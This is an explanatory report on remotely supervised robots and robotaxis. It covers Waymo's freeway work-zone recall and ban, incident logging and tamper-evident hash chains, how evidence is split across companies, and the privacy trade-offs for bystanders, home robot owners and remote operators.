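Waymo responded faster when its cars began driving into freeway work zones. On April 11, 2026, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on April 19. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

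On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the work zones, had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not identify who first noticed the cars.

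Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. The new software reached all 3,871 affected vehicles between June 16 and June 29, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents. It improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be inside one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more for a car that had already entered a work zone. The recall report puts the first return to freeways on June 25, while *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts it in late July. The earlier trips may not have carried passengers.

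Federal follow-up does little to show whether a fix like this works. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, calls for eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly count how many vehicles have received the remedy. These counts are useful when owners must bring their cars to a dealer, but Waymo owns its whole fleet and had updated all of it by the end of June.

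On November 5, a little over four months after the update was complete, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video of the encounter spread widely.

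The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson said the Interstate 280 incident had also contributed to the order. Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the order doesn't apply. It described the episodes as largely isolated and noted that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

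### A good crash record and a freeway ban

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures are compatible with the DMV's finding, because a car that enters a work zone and hits nobody isn't included in the crash count, even if it passes within a few feet of a road crew.

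Averages over many miles also combine results from different versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised this problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The school bus defect, for example, first appeared with the August 2025 software release, so safe miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed it.

A fair argument against banning Waymo altogether is that a car that prevents many injuries should stay on the road while its maker works on rare faults. The DMV did not impose such a ban. Its restriction covers the roads where the fault appeared, and the cars still give over half a million rides a week on surface streets. However, the restriction may push some trips onto city streets, which have their own risks.

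To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The department has given no timeline, and the conditions made public so far don't set a threshold for passing.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Any takeover to keep a car out of a work zone would be direct evidence that the fault remains. But the state's new reporting rules might not cover those takeovers, because the car could be driving into the closure with all its systems running as designed. If they don't, the DMV would have to request reports of the takeovers.

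## Recording who decided what

In the Austin school bus case, investigators may never learn why the remote agent answered "No" if nobody recorded the agent's screen.

An investigator reconstructing an intervention needs to know what the robot sensed, what its software inferred, what question it sent the supervisor, what the supervisor's screen showed and when, what the supervisor answered, which command the robot executed, and which software version it was running. Engineers need the version so they can replay the saved camera images through the same software and see whether it repeats the mistake, since a newer version might not.

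### A log of one crossing

Suppose a delivery robot requests permission to cross a road, its supervisor approves, and a cyclist collides with the robot and breaks a wrist. The table shows what a good log might contain, with times in seconds after 2:05 p.m.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Robot | Waiting at curb, software version 4.2, parked van blocks part of the view; sends "Is it clear to cross?" with live video |
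| 4.2 | Workstation | Question and video open on the supervisor's screen |
| 5.0 | Robot | Camera picks up a cyclist 30 m away; software labels it "parked bicycle" |
| 8.8 | Workstation | Supervisor presses "Yes"; picture on screen captured by the robot at 8.6 |
| 9.0 | Robot | Receives "Yes" |
| 9.1 | Robot | Executes "cross" at 1.4 m/s |
| 11.0 | Robot | Detects a collision |

The picture's capture time is the most useful entry. It shows that the video was live when the supervisor answered, so the cyclist had probably been on the screen for about 3.6 seconds. An attentive person should have noticed the cyclist in that time, so the supervisor seems careless. The software also contributed by labeling the moving cyclist as a parked bicycle.

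Without the capture time, investigators couldn't rule out that the video froze at 4.5 seconds, before the cyclist came into view. In that case, the supervisor would have looked at an empty road for more than four seconds and answered reasonably. More of the blame would then fall on whoever designed or ran a video link that could freeze without warning. The robot's copy of the video can't settle this, because it shows only what the robot sent.

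A wrong clock could also clear the supervisor. Without the capture time, the same log entries fit both columns of this table:

| | Both clocks are right | Workstation clock is 4 s fast |
|---|---|---|
| Question takes | 4.2 s to reach the screen | 0.2 s to reach the screen |
| Cyclist comes into view | At 5.0 | At 5.0 |
| Supervisor presses "Yes" | At 8.8 | At 4.8 |
| Answer takes | 0.2 s to reach the robot | 4.2 s to reach the robot |

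If the clock was fast, the supervisor answered before the cyclist was visible, and the robot acted on an old answer. A check for expired commands might not have helped, because an answer timestamped 8.8 that arrives at 9.0 looks new. The two delays add up to 4.4 seconds in both columns, so an investigator can't tell from these times which message was slow. Companies can avoid the problem by synchronizing the clocks regularly and logging the remaining error.

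### Crash recorders and mode recorders

Cars already have event data recorders, which save measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. They may keep as little as 30 seconds of data, compared with 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's flight recorder, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). UN Regulation 160 does not require them to record the vehicle's identity or location, information about the driver, or the date and time. The recorder can help establish how hard a car braked, but without those details its data are hard to match with a remote agent's log.

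Automated vehicles can also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the driving system was on. This helps investigators establish whether a human or the system was driving, but the mode at the moment of impact can mislead them. In the Tempe crash, Uber's driving system disengaged 0.02 seconds before impact, so a record of that moment alone would suggest that the operator was driving.

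The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) goes further by requiring a fully automated vehicle to record every request it sends to a remote operator and every input it gets back. Each entry includes the date, time, position and software version, and the reason where appropriate. The vehicle must also have cameras that let the operator assess the situation, but the required records don't include what appeared on the operator's screen.

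The recorded times can be off by up to a second. In the crossing example, if the robot's clock were off by that much and the investigator had to rely on clock times, they could conclude only that the cyclist was on the screen for between 2.6 and 4.6 seconds. The Commission recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to six months of use. That is about 14 a day, enough for seven help requests and their answers. Once the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest, subject to any legal rules on how long data must remain available.

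### The ethical black box

In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of the flight recorder, called the "ethical black box". It continuously records what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, and its internal state, including high-level decisions. The draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) allows the recorder to be either a separate device or a software module.

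Recording the robot's internal state is the most ambitious part. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes robots with an "ethical governor", software that handles ethical reasoning, and argues that a record of its states would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That could work for a governor that follows written rules, but the record for a neural network could be millions of numbers that no engineer can interpret. Saving the network's inputs, outputs and exact software version would be more useful, because engineers could then test what changes the result.

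The box keeps only the most recent data. If it held 25 hours and the cyclist complained two days after the crossing, the record would be gone unless the robot had detected the collision and saved it.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested the box in a mock accident. Volunteers acted out the accident, which involved a person wearing a robotic frame on the upper body. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed that person and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the box's data. Interviews can supply information missing from a robot's log, such as why someone stood where they did. They are less reliable for brief details, such as what appeared on a screen for four seconds several weeks earlier.

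A recorder inside the robot also can't capture what a remote supervisor's screen displayed. A remotely supervised robot needs a second recorder at the supervisor's workstation, and the two recorders need a common clock or a shared number for each request.

### What the UN rules record

The UN rules of June 2026 include requirements for the DSSAD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarizes advice from the UN group on recorders, the DSSAD must record when the automated driving feature turns on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. Around a triggering event such as a collision, it must also save continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors. In April, the group agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after, GlobalAutoRegs reported.

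For the delivery robot, that window would start at 4.0, just before the question reached the supervisor. If the supervisor had taken 20 seconds to answer, the images would begin long after the question. In Austin, the car passed the school bus without a collision, so a recorder triggered only by crashes would have saved no images. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group was still discussing in March whether and how to record near misses.

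The summary of the guidance doesn't mention questions to remote staff, their answers or their screens. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to "remote" in the text of the regulation that countries were due to vote on in June, but only one defined term, "remote termination". WMG asked for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Without them, one manufacturer could log a supervisor's "Yes" as an intervention while another treated it as routine data and kept no record.

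Closing these gaps would take an amendment. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to let the UN working group on automated driving draft changes to the new rules. For now, a manufacturer could meet the EU's recording rules for remote requests without keeping a record of the image on which an answer was based.

### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

Even a complete log is of little use if the company that keeps it can secretly change an entry after an accident. EU rules require "adequate protection against manipulation" but do not specify a method. A hash chain is a common one.

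A hash function turns any piece of data, from a single word to an hour of video, into a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries:

1. The workstation computes a fingerprint of the first entry.
2. It computes the second fingerprint from the second entry and the first fingerprint together, the third from the third entry and the second fingerprint, and so on.
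3. It regularly sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company.
4. After an accident, an investigator recomputes the chain from the entries and compares the result with the outside copy.

A simplified version uses two-digit fingerprints. Each entry has a number, and adding seven times the previous fingerprint to it and keeping the last two digits gives the entry's fingerprint. The company that employs the supervisor could later change the answer from "Yes" (52) to "No" (53).

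| Entry | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Calculation after the edit | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asks (31) | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Supervisor answers | 7 × 31 + 52 = 269 | 69 | 7 × 31 + 53 = 270 | 70 |
| Robot crosses (18) | 7 × 69 + 18 = 501 | 01 | 7 × 70 + 18 = 508 | 08 |

If the company leaves the old fingerprints in place, they no longer match the entries. If it replaces them all, the chain ends in 08, which doesn't match the outside copy, 01. With only two digits, a forger could quickly find a different entry that also leads to 01. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

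The outside copy has to be recent. If the workstation sends one every hour, the company could have most of an hour after an accident to rewrite its log. A fingerprint is short enough that the workstation could easily send one after every answer.

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is added. If the workstation's software writes "live video" while the picture is frozen, the chain preserves that false entry. It also preserves the wrong timestamps produced by a clock that is four seconds fast, and it can't reveal an event that the software never logged. A hash chain would not have helped in the Cruise case, because the complaint was that officials saw only part of a video, not that someone had altered it. Checking whether an entry is true takes separate evidence, such as the robot's own record of the answer it received.

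### When five companies hold the evidence

Several companies may each hold part of the log. Suppose the crossing took place in a business park. The robot's maker buys its object-recognition software from a model supplier, a contractor employs the supervisor, and a network provider carries the video.

| Company | What it holds | How it can deny fault |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The robot's log and video | The robot waited, asked and followed the answer |
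| Model supplier | Test results for version 4.2 | The maker decided how far to rely on the labels |
| Site owner | Video from a camera near the crossing | The maker chose where the robot crosses |
| Staffing contractor | The workstation's log and training records | The supervisor answered from the picture on the screen |
| Network provider | Records of delays and lost data | The average delay met the contract |

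All five statements could be true. A four-second freeze would barely change a monthly average, so the network provider could meet its contract and still have cut off the supervisor's view of the cyclist. The contractor needs the provider's detailed records for its defense. If the provider deletes them after 30 days and the cyclist's lawyer first writes after 45, the remaining records may not establish whether the supervisor was careless.

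A shared log format would make the pieces easier to combine, but it wouldn't make anyone record the screen or keep the data longer. Draft UN guidance would require DSSAD data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. For the crossing, the most useful addition would be a request number that all the companies' systems log.

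Naming one company as responsible deals with more of the problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to arrange with suppliers and service providers for their safety management to meet the rules. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even if others help run the system. The operating manual must also document who does which job.

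If a similar rule covered the delivery robot, its maker couldn't answer a regulator by pointing to the contractor. It would therefore have a reason to require in its contracts that everyone save their records as soon as the robot reports a collision. This is probably the cheapest improvement, because each company already has its part of the evidence on the day of the accident. But the duty concerns technical compliance and doesn't settle who compensates the cyclist. It could also leave all the evidence with the company that has the most to lose from it.

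Independent investigators are the main protection against that. After a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026, investigators had video from the car's own cameras and a school surveillance camera, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). They can check the company's evidence against the school's video, but that video can't show what the remote agent in Michigan saw when directing the car to the curb afterwards.

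Investigators also need to know that a remote worker took part before they can ask for that worker's records. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, wants federal crash reports to record whether one did. The carmakers' US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), is more wary of disclosure and warned that the UN rules could put confidential business information and people's privacy at risk. Confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees a log and what they may publish, but a weak reason to keep the log from an accident investigator.

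Access also depends on having an investigator. The NTSB examines only some transportation accidents, and is unlikely to examine one that broke a cyclist's wrist in a business park. The cyclist would probably have to sue, and would first have to learn that the supervisor worked for a separate contractor, before the contractor deleted its log.

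## Monitoring robots without exposing people

The records that could help the injured cyclist also contain information about other people. A delivery robot waiting at a curb films everyone who walks past, and a recording of the supervisor's screen shows how quickly and carefully the supervisor works.

Unlike customers, bystanders haven't accepted a company's terms, and they usually can't tell whether a passing robot is recording. In a home, one person buys the robot, but it also films partners, children and guests. Supervisors may have to accept monitoring to keep their jobs, so their agreement is weak evidence of free consent.

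Robots' video of bystanders can end up with the police. After two men tried to steal one of the sidewalk robots that Serve Robotics uses to deliver food in Los Angeles, the company gave the robot's video to the police, the news site 404 Media reported in 2023. The robots' cameras also film everyone else on the sidewalk. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), warned that a subpoena, a search warrant or a hacker could expose data that users of home robots think of as private.

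The best-known leak of robot images from inside homes came from stored training data, so restricting what a supervisor sees live would not have prevented it. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in private groups on Facebook and other sites. The vacuum's maker, iRobot, had sent the pictures to Scale AI, whose contract workers label images to train software, and some of those workers had posted them. According to iRobot, the people in the homes had signed agreements and the vacuums carried stickers with a notice that they were recording. Several testers later told the magazine that they felt misled.

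### The terms for home robots

Some new home robots let a stranger look around the house and move things in it. NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, went on sale in October 2025. Owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know, according to Jang, Sleeper and Børnich's *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (2025). In June 2026, the product page, 1X's *NEO*, still described an expert who can "remotely supervise its actions". Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) more bluntly describes what engineers would call teleoperation: an employee wearing a virtual reality headset takes over the robot and sees what it sees, and the company records the session for training.

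1X's chief executive acknowledged that people would do most of the work remotely at first, The Jerusalem Post reported. An operator may take control only at times the owner chooses and with the owner's approval. While an operator controls the robot, 1X also promised to blur people and keep the robot out of rooms the owner has marked, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X planned its first deliveries to private US customers by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, so there is little experience yet of how well these protections work.

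They are also hard to find in the documents that early buyers accepted. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a buyer who pays the $200 deposit confirms having read and consented to the privacy policy. But 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with the website, orders and job applications. It sets no fixed retention period and doesn't mention video from the robot or remote operators. The terms of sale, which might cover both, appear only at purchase. Buyers can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they have a chance to read the terms before committing.

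In its FAQ, quoted by TechRadar, 1X promises not to sell the data or build profiles of customers, and customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO. The choice matters most at the beginning because, according to McGee, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" sensitive data from a model that a company has already trained on it.

The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Figure, another humanoid maker, is more explicit about cameras. It covers photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings. The company may use these to improve its services, disclose them to service providers and keep them for "as long as necessary". In July, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the policy still covered such recordings. Figure also states that it does not knowingly collect data from anyone under 18, but this will be difficult to avoid if its robots work in homes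 with children.

When Weave's laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, gets stuck, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds, with access to cameras on its head and wrists, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. If folding took 90 minutes and needed 12 corrections of 10 seconds, the operator would need two minutes of video instead of the 90 needed to do the whole job. Weave's newer Isaac 1 can also physically disable its cameras when idle, New Atlas reported. If owners can see a cover over the lens, they don't have to trust the company's software.

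### What each protection removes

Most protections work by removing information, some of which the supervisor or an investigator may need.

| Protection | What goes in | What the supervisor sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the robot | Sensor data that never leave the robot | A short message, such as "path blocked" | The chance to notice that the message is wrong |
| Blurring or replacing people | Live video | The scene with smeared or computer-generated people | Faces, gaze and sometimes gestures |
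| Outlines or object maps | Video and distance measurements | Lines or labeled boxes | Text, color and anything the software missed |
| Video only after a help request | Live video that the robot withholds until it asks | Ordinary video for a short time | The moments before the request, and errors the robot doesn't notice |
| No-go zones | A map with closed rooms or hours | Nothing from those rooms | Help in those rooms, even in an emergency |
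| Short retention | Recorded video | Everything, live | Evidence that someone asks for too late |
| Logged access | The name of each viewer and the time | Everything | Some of the supervisor's own privacy |

Blurring is the most familiar protection, but it can hide what the supervisor needs to see. At road works, a supervisor deciding whether a worker is waving the car through needs to see the worker's hands and which way they are facing. A computer-generated figure in the same pose could show the gesture without revealing the worker's identity, as long as the software copies the pose correctly.

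Blurring also has to work in every frame. If the software misses a person in 1% of frames and the video runs at 10 frames a second, the chance of at least one clear picture in 10 seconds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the misses are independent. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so some people would stay hidden throughout while others would appear clearly for seconds at a time.

A robot that sends video only after it requests help could include the previous ten seconds, which would show the supervisor what led to the problem. The supervisor still couldn't catch a mistake the robot made with high confidence, because the robot wouldn't request help.

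Logging access leaves the picture intact, so it interferes least with the supervisor's work. It deters snooping only if someone reads the log. It would not have stopped the Roomba leak by itself, because the workers who posted the pictures had permission to open them.

### Testing filters on operators

*The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment on how much filters hinder the operator. The researchers began with two surveys. When they asked 50 people what would worry them about a remotely operated home robot, 22 mentioned privacy and 18 mentioned harm to people or property. These worries conflict because restricting the operator's view to protect privacy may lead to more accidents.

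In the second survey, 47 people rated pictures of objects such as credit cards and pills after the team had applied four filters. They preferred the filter that merges similar neighboring pixels into flat patches and changes their colors, which removes text but keeps the shapes of objects. The team avoided filters that have to recognize sensitive objects first, because companies want human operators partly to handle objects that software can't recognize.

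Eighteen people then used a two-armed robot to put three objects into a box within four minutes. Each person worked with three views:

- **Clear:** ordinary video and a three-dimensional image.
- **Obscured:** the patch filter, with the background blacked out and color removed from the three-dimensional image.
- **Boxes:** only a plain box around each object on the table.

The number of objects people moved did not differ reliably between the clear and obscured views. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points better for privacy. The box view was difficult at first, but people improved greatly with practice.

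Butler and colleagues also asked participants to spy, which meant learning as much as possible about the objects. They could move the robot to do this, for example by holding labels up to the camera, and then took a quiz. With the clear view, they scored twice as high when spying as when only doing the chore. With the obscured and box views, spying did not reliably raise their scores.

The result is encouraging for clearing a table, but 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance. The team did not measure accidental damage, and the robot was in the same room, so there was no network delay. A filter that hides the print on a pill bottle would be dangerous if the robot had to fetch the right medicine.

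A missing camera view can also lead to mistakes. Most of the unnecessary interventions in Bogg and Birrell's experiment happened while passengers were getting in or out, which the forward camera didn't show clearly. A camera facing the door might have prevented many of these interventions, but it would have filmed every passenger.

In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people from 15 households to design privacy protections while interacting with a real robot. The households wanted to schedule when rooms were off limits to the robot, cover its cameras, store data only at home and set deletion dates. The paper's recommendations include using simple motion sensors for routine work and turning on cameras only after a spoken command. But participants might not use the protections they designed at home, partly because of the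 effort. All but one of the households included an adult with a four-year degree, so other households may want something different. The study didn't measure how well an operator could work under these restrictions.

Public opinion is divided even before people have used such robots. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about NEO learning from data in the home, 409 of the 870 who answered were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, while 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy. Only 48 were happy to let it train in their home. The respondents chose to answer, so the poll can't represent buyers in general.

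### Publishing counts without exposing anyone

The public needs to know how often supervisors intervene, but doesn't need the video. Even a count can identify a customer. If a company reports one intervention on a street where it has only one customer, the neighbors can tell whose robot needed help.

Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about any single record. The simplest method adds random noise to a count:

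published count = true count + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε

Laplace noise is a random number that is usually close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise. The method guarantees that adding or removing one intervention changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most exp(ε).

Suppose a company's operators intervened 412 times in a month, and the company chooses ε = 0.5. The noise then has a scale of 2. The published count might be 409, and it will be within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. The factor exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so a neighbor who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular intervention had happened could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the published count. This limit holds even if the neighbor knew about all the other interventions.

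This protects only a single intervention. If a household's robot could need help up to 30 times a month, hiding the household's whole contribution would take 30 times as much noise. The published count could then easily be off by 180, which would make a count of 412 unreliable but hardly matter in a count of 400,000. Publishing the same count repeatedly with fresh noise also weakens the protection, because a reader could average the results. After ten releases, the total ε would be 5, which allows a factor of about 148.

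The method is useless for investigating a single crash because the noise is designed to hide what happened in any one case. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a supervisor intervened, so the true count is 0 or 1. With the same noise, a guess based on the published number would be right only 61% of the time.

It also doesn't address the objection of companies that call their intervention rates confidential business information, as some robotaxi companies did when Senator Markey asked for them. An error of 6 in a total of 412 protects the people in the records, but competitors would still learn nearly the exact total. The companies would have to defend withholding the totals on commercial grounds, because privacy would no longer be a good reason.

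### Proving that a robot followed a rule

Secure hardware is one way to let a regulator check whether a robot stayed out of a bedroom without having to watch video of the room. A protected part of the robot's processor runs an approved checking program on the sensor data, then signs the result together with a fingerprint of the program. The regulator sees "no entry" and can verify which program produced that result. The regulator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the sensors.

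A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. A robotaxi could send out a fingerprint of its log each evening. It could later prove that the log matching that fingerprint records a speed of zero whenever a school bus's signals were on, without disclosing where the car had been.

The proof would show only that the log follows the rule. If the log wrongly recorded the signals as off, the proof would still be valid even though the car had passed the bus illegally. Producing a proof about a neural network's analysis of video also takes far more computing than running the network, so it is more practical to start with a rule about logged speeds or positions.

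Demonstrations so far have covered simpler tasks. In *PhotoProof* (2016), Naveh and Tromer proved that small photographs differed from signed originals only by permitted edits, such as cropping. A similar proof could show that a blurred video came from an authentic recording. In *Secure and Secret Cooperation in Robot Swarms* (2021), Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tested a related technique that let robots show one another they had completed steps of a mission without knowing its overall goals. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a working robotaxi or home robot proving from its own video that it obeyed a rule.

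### Data protection law and continuous video

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, video of a recognizable person is personal data even if nobody has looked up their name. An exemption for purely household activities may cover an owner who films their own kitchen, but not the company that receives the video. The owner can lose the exemption by filming outside. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a home security camera that also recorded a public street.

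A company needs a legal basis for each purpose. A delivery robot has to process images of pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but that takes seconds and requires no storage. Answering a help request may take a minute. Training new software can mean keeping video for months. A customer's contract can't authorize any of this for a passerby, so the company would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the passerby's. Its case is strong for avoiding collisions and weaker for training, especially if blurred video would be enough.

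The company must also tell people about the recording, for example with a notice on the robot that links to the details. It must formally assess the risks before any large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. Europe's data protection authorities recommend deleting most surveillance video within a few days and expect a stronger justification for keeping it longer than 72 hours. Under that schedule, a cyclist who complained after two days could still get the video, but it would be gone if they waited two weeks to see a lawyer.

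The United States has no general federal equivalent. Twenty states had data privacy laws by April 2025, according to TechRadar. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because the dog's face recognition conflicted with the state's biometric privacy law.

### Watching the supervisor

Protecting customers' privacy can mean watching robot supervisors more closely. Butler and colleagues imagined that service companies would vet home-robot operators, let customers rate them and audit their work. A log of who opened which video also records how fast each employee works. A virtual reality headset must track the wearer's head movements, so its data could help show whether an operator had stopped to read a customer's bank statement.

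Attention monitoring raises the same problem. Software at the workstation could analyze a supervisor's gaze, sound an alarm when they look away, and store only the time of each alarm. This prevents managers from studying every glance, but it removes evidence that the supervisor was looking at the right part of the screen.

In the EU, an employer usually can't rely on consent for such monitoring, because employees aren't free to refuse. It has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and tell staff about it. In Germany, the works council, if there is one, also has a say over technology that can monitor employees. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban generally covers a system that rates how cheerful an operator looks, but it allows a drowsiness alarm, because fatigue doesn't count as an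 emotion under the Act.

Uber filmed its operators in Tempe but made little use of the video before the fatal crash. Afterwards, the video helped establish how long the operator had looked down. A company that films its staff for safety should review enough of the video to correct bad habits early, or the recordings will mainly serve to assign blame.

### When the deleted detail is the evidence

Suppose the delivery company in the crossing example stores an object map instead of its video. The software had labeled the moving cyclist "parked bicycle", so the map would show a parked bicycle and an otherwise empty road. But the supervisor's live video showed the cyclist moving. The stored map would wrongly suggest that the supervisor had no reason to wait, and it would hide the software's error.

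Deletion can also hurt an innocent supervisor. If the video froze and no one saved what the screen showed, the supervisor would have only their own account to set against a log entry that reads "Yes".

The GDPR partly addresses this conflict. A company may refuse to delete data that it needs for a legal claim, and a person who needs the data for a claim can require the company to keep it. American courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. These rules help only if someone acts before the data is automatically deleted.

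Incident-triggered retention saves the video around certain events and deletes the rest. Help requests make good triggers because each one marks a decision by a supervisor. If a robot asks for help once an hour, saving 30 seconds around each request keeps less than 1% of its video. Collisions, hard braking and complaints can also be triggers. The method loses the video of any event that neither the robot nor a person notices before the video is deleted.

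Sealed storage keeps everything for a fixed period but encrypts it so that nobody can watch it during routine work. The system destroys the key when the period ends. Until then, the protection depends on who holds the key. If the company holds it alone, a manager could browse the video or decline to look for evidence that would clear a supervisor.

Dual authorization splits the video's decryption key so that opening the video takes two parties. A simple method uses a straight line whose value at x = 0 is the key. Suppose the key is 58 and the line is y = 58 + 7x. The company gets the value at x = 1, which is 65, the supervisor's union gets the value at x = 2, which is 72, and an independent body gets the value at x = 3, which is 79. Any two of them can combine their values to draw the line and find the key. One value alone is not enough, because a line can pass through it and any possible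 key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. With three shares, no single party can block access by refusing to cooperate or losing its share.

| Method | Robot detects a collision | First complaint after two weeks | Employee wants to browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything after 24 hours | Lost unless someone acts that day | Lost | Can see the last day |
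| Incident-triggered retention | Saved | Lost unless another trigger saved it | Can see the saved clips |
| Sealed for 90 days, company holds the key | Available if the company agrees | Available if the company agrees | Needs access to the key |
| Sealed for 90 days, two of three must agree | Available if two agree | Available if two agree | Needs a second key holder |

For robots in public places, a combination seems best. The company could seal short clips around every help request and incident for 90 days, require keys from two of the three parties to open them, and delete the remaining video within a few days. That would preserve the supervisor's screen in the crossing case and discard most footage of passersby. It costs more than ordinary storage, and a court could still order the parties to open the clips. Two key holders could also collude, and nobody represents the cyclist unless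 the independent body does.

Home robots are a harder case because the household has the strongest claim to control the video. Participants in Li and colleagues' study wanted to store it at home and choose when to delete it. That would protect them from the company, but if the robot injured a guest, the owner could delete the only record of what the operator had seen. The robot could seal a clip of each collision so that, for a month, the owner could not watch or erase it alone, though some owners may not want a robot that stores evidence against them.
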